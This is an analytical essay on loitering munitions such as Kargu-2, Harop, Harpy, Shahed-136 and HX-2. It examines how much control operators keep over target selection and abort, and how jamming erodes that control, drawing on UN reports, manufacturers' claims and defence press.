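Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. It weighs 7 kg, has a range of 10 km and can fly for 30 minutes. It became famous in 2021, when a UN panel of experts reported on the civil war in Libya. According to the panel, forces allied to the government in Tripoli had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters in March 2020, using armed drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

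The panel's account of the incident takes up one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages. As Bode and Watts point out, the panel implied but did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed or injured anyone, and it did not specify whether the weapons were in an autonomous mode at the time. Many news outlets nonetheless presented the incident as the first autonomous attack on people.

A weapon can attack without a data connection by flying to coordinates that a person entered before launch, by following a vehicle that an operator marked before the connection failed, or by finding and attacking a target without any human choice. Only the third would be full autonomy. The panel's word "find" suggests full autonomy, but STM's 2018 promotional video described fire-and-forget attacks "through entry of the target coordinates", which would leave the choice with a person.

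STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier advertising, which offered "both autonomous and manual modes". After the UN report, STM dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of attacks and began to stress the man in the loop. Bode and Watts think STM changed only how it described the weapon.

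If they are right, the debate about autonomous weapons had made STM more careful in its advertising by 2021 but had not changed its product. This is also a reason not to rely too heavily on IAI's brochures, which serve the same purpose as STM's.

### Why jamming takes away the abort first

Both sides in Ukraine jam each other's drones. Calibre Defence's *Auterion and Airlogix partner for mass production of autonomous drones* says Russian electronic warfare "makes autonomous drones necessary" there, though the article is about companies that want to sell them.

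A jammer near the target has a large advantage over a distant operator, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the two transmitters are equally powerful and use similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to command signal at the drone is roughly

J / S = (d₁ / d₂)²

where d₁ is the distance from the operator to the drone and d₂ is the distance from the jammer to the drone. With the operator 10 km away and the jammer 500 m away, the jamming is 400 times stronger than the command. At 100 m it is 10,000 times stronger. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help the operator, but the odds get worse for him as the drone approaches the target.

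The video travels in the other direction, to a receiver beside the operator. The jammer is about as far from that receiver as the drone is, so it has no such advantage there. An operator may therefore lose the ability to send commands while he can still see the video. For example, he could see a bus pull up next to the truck and be unable to abort the attack.

If a small drone flying at 100 km/h stops receiving commands 500 m from a truck, it needs another 18 seconds to arrive. A truck driving at 40 km/h moves 200 m in that time, so the drone will miss if it flies straight on. With an automatic tracker, it can still hit the truck if the operator has already marked it. The operator has selected the target and approved the attack, but he cannot stop it during those 18 seconds. A Harop operator without a relay similarly cannot stop the attack at the end of a vertical dive 200 km away.

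Tracking does not help if jamming begins before the operator can identify the target. From 1.7 km away, a camera with a 10-degree field of view shows a 12 m truck about 77 pixels long, as in the estimate for the bus in Nagorno-Karabakh. From 5 km, the same truck is only about 26 pixels long, probably too few to distinguish a missile launcher from a fuel tanker. The operator has had time to choose a target if the link fails at 1 km, but if it fails at 5 km, the designer must either accept that many drones will miss or let software recognise the target.

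Harop can stay in the air for hours, so it could wait outside the jammed area until the jammer moved or somebody destroyed it. A Kargu-2 can fly for only 30 minutes and cannot wait long, so designers of small weapons have a stronger reason to add recognition software.

Outside observers often struggle to tell which kind of software a weapon has. Videos of Lancet attacks from late 2023 onwards show a box locked on to the target, but the box would look the same whether the software had found the vehicle itself or was tracking one the operator had marked.

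The German company Helsing advertises that HX-2, a strike drone it unveiled in December 2024, can search for, re-identify and attack targets without a continuous data connection. It also promises that a person will stay in or on the loop for all critical decisions. Both can be true if a person picks the target while the link works and the software then finds the same target again, as the word "re-identify" suggests. But if HX-2 finds a new target while the link is down, the operator can neither approve the attack nor stop it.

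Armies can also protect the operator's control instead of replacing it. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail an optical fibre, which carries commands and video without radio. Jammers do not affect the fibre, so the operator can abort until almost the moment of impact. The spool limits the range to a few tens of kilometres, so fibre would not work for a weapon like Harop, which has a 200 km datalink.

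An enemy can still interfere with a weapon that has no operator by disrupting its satellite navigation or setting out decoy radars. StrategyPage's *Taiwan Creates a Smaller and Smarter Loitering Munition* (2022) nevertheless states that Harop "cannot be jammed" when it operates autonomously.

### Shaheds that gain a camera

The Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia calls Geran-2, initially allowed even less human control after launch than Harpy, but it also gave the machine less freedom because a person chose the target. According to analysts whom Bode and Watts cite, it weighs about 200 kg and flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. It may be able to receive new coordinates in flight, but it could not hit a moving target. Bode and Watts left it out of their catalogue, partly because they doubted that it counted as a loitering munition.

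TWZ's *Taiwan Shows Off Its Radar-Killing Kamikaze Drones* notes that the Shahed resembles Harpy and that variants can carry an anti-radiation seeker. Since 2025, Ukrainian officials have also reported that the wreckage of some Shahed-type drones contains cameras and radio links, the two things IAI added to Harpy.

The reason is probably similar, because coordinates entered hours before an attack are useless against a train or an air-defence truck that has moved. Concern for civilians is an unlikely motive, since Russia has repeatedly sent Shaheds against Ukrainian cities. The Shahed is therefore useful evidence about Harop, because it suggests that a military can want a camera and a datalink on a one-way drone for purely practical reasons.

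A loitering munition's camera and radio link are not enough to show whether the operator or the machine decides to attack. A camera can help the drone navigate when satellite signals fail, or supply images to recognition software, without an operator ever approving an attack. A radio link may carry only the drone's position.

### Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy in the United States

In June 2026 IAI licensed all three weapons to Palladyne AI, an American software company that had moved into manufacturing in late 2025. Palladyne has exclusive rights to make and market them in the United States (Palladyne AI, 2026). It will adapt them to American requirements and make components, while IAI will provide engineering support and key subsystems.

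Palladyne's first goal was a US Army competition for a weapon that could attack air defences more than 100 km away. The Army expected to award a prototype contract worth $100 million to $200 million in October 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026). It is unclear whether the Army has done so. It had not asked for radar homing, and Palladyne's chief executive, Ben Wolff, planned to offer it as an extra: "Maybe somebody will bite and maybe they won't." Palladyne is therefore offering Harpy, which it advertises as "Fully autonomous", without a known American requirement for its radar homing.

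Palladyne also plans to add its own software, SwarmOS, which would let the weapons share sensor data with each other, with other aircraft and with control stations. Wolff said it could run on their existing hardware. Harop's users do not currently have this proposed function.

If it works, it could combine Harpy's and Harop's strengths. A Harpy that detected a radar could send the radar's position to a nearby Harop, whose operator could look at the site with the camera. Together, the two weapons would do roughly what Mini Harpy does alone, and the radar's crew could no longer escape just by switching it off. The weapons could also divide targets among themselves, a task that IAI's plan of 2000 left to people at a ground station. Breaking Defense does not report who would approve an attack in either case.

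Palladyne AI describes the operator's role in Harop inconsistently. Its comparison table lists Harop's guidance as "EO/IR + MITL", meaning a camera and a man in the loop, but recommends the weapon for "Autonomous collaborative strike". Its *Aerospace & Defense* describes Harop as attacking "under human supervisory control", which sounds more like an operator on the loop.

Wolff had been just as ambiguous about Palladyne's own software before the agreement. Magill (2025), in *Palladyne AI's Defense Technology Keeps Humans in the Loop*, quotes him as saying that people can "supervise, interrupt and redirect machine performance at any time". Despite the article's title, this describes a person on the loop, since somebody who can interrupt an attack need not have approved it. That person can also intervene only while the link works, not "at any time".

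Even with the American material, it remains unclear whether Harop can home on radar, though the evidence points slightly towards a camera alone. Palladyne's table lists only a camera for Harop, only radar homing for Harpy and both for Mini Harpy. The joint announcement says Mini Harpy combines the "respective seekers" of the two larger weapons, which implies that each has one. StrategyPage's 2022 article still states as fact that Harop homes on radar, but it also lists Germany as a customer, although the German army never bought the weapon. Bode and Watts put Harop in their anti-radiation category, but they sort weapons by intended target, and the only target sensor they describe on Harop is its camera.

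### Agreements, tests and orders

In September 2026, UVision announced that the Estonian company LendurAI would develop software for its loitering munitions, for the armed forces of an unnamed NATO country. The companies did not disclose the contract's value, the number of weapons or the model. CPM Defence Network's *Uvision integriert KI-gestützte Autonomie in UxV* (2026) lists the intended improvements as support for the operator, more robust navigation, resilience on missions and effectiveness in complex surroundings. The list does not include target selection, so a Hero munition that can navigate without satellite signals may still need a person to choose its target.

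An earlier UVision project could change the operator's work more. Defence Industries' *UVision Unveils AI-Based Common Operating System for Unified Loitering Munition Operations* (2025) describes one system for operating several types of loitering munition at once. An operator who supervises six weapons instead of one has, on average, a sixth of the time to study each picture, unless software selects the pictures he needs to see.

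Another Israeli company, Axon Vision, has sold software that goes further, covering the whole sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. C-UAS Hub's *Axon Vision secures order for AI-powered targeting system* reports an order worth about 2 million shekels from an unnamed manufacturer of loitering munitions. The order is small, and it does not establish that any army lets the software attack without approval.

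Engineers can now build a weapon that chooses its own target from those a camera can see. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone did this using a map that a person had drawn. The map seems to have served a similar purpose to the patrol area that a Harpy crew programs before launch. A successful strike is evidence that the method can work, but not that soldiers have the weapon or that it can tell a missile truck from a civilian one.

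Calibre Defence reports that Germany has ordered loitering munitions from Helsing and Stark, some 15 years after the WABEP trials, in which two ground stations had to verify a target before Harop attacked. The orders do not show how many people will check each target or which automatic functions German crews will be allowed to use.

### Which decisions stay with the operator

The table compares how these weapons work, as described by their manufacturers and by specialists who have studied them. Several entries on what happens when the link fails are inferences from the design.

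| Weapon | Who selects the target | Who approves the attack | If the link fails | Can anyone stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop | The operator | The operator | Unknown before selection; probably continues once in the dive | Yes, while the link works and there is height to pull out |
| Switchblade 300 | The operator | The operator | Can probably keep tracking a target already marked | Yes, while the link works |
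| Chien Hsiang, radar-homing version | The weapon, from a list of signals | Nobody after launch | Needs no link to attack | The weapon aborts if the radar switches off |
| Kargu-2 | The operator, according to STM; possibly the weapon | The operator, according to STM | Could attack without a link, according to the UN panel | Only with a working link |
| Shahed-136, original version | The crew, before launch | The crew, before launch | Needs no link to attack | Probably not |
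| HX-2 | The operator, perhaps with software | A person, according to Helsing | Can search and attack, according to Helsing | Only with a working link |

In most weapons that use a camera, the operator still chooses the target. AeroVironment, UVision and Elbit all followed IAI in this, and Helsing and STM at least promise a version of it. In 2026 the exceptions are still mostly radar hunters, weapons aimed at fixed coordinates and demonstrations. Manufacturers generally advertise operator control, which suggests that it was more than a way to cope with the poor software of 2000. Otherwise they would probably have advertised its removal once the software improved, much as IAI advertises Harpy's autonomy. However, STM's change of wording suggests that advertising and design can differ.

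The operator's ability to stop an attack has always depended on the link to the weapon. In 2009, long before drones were jammed over Ukraine, Harop's operator could lose the link when the weapon dropped below the horizon. Jamming makes this loss more common and can cause it earlier, before the operator has found a target rather than in the last seconds of a dive. If the link fails during the dive, a tracker can keep the weapon on the target the operator chose, but if it fails before the operator has found one, software has to choose the target or the attack has to be abandoned.

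An army that insists on operator control can program its weapons to break off an attack whenever they lose the link. That is acceptable if jamming is rare or the weapons are cheap. It is much harder to accept if the enemy can protect every truck with a jammer, because the weapons would then fail most often against the targets that matter most. Ukraine and Russia face this problem every day, whereas a peacetime buyer can promise to keep a person in the loop without yet missing targets as a result.
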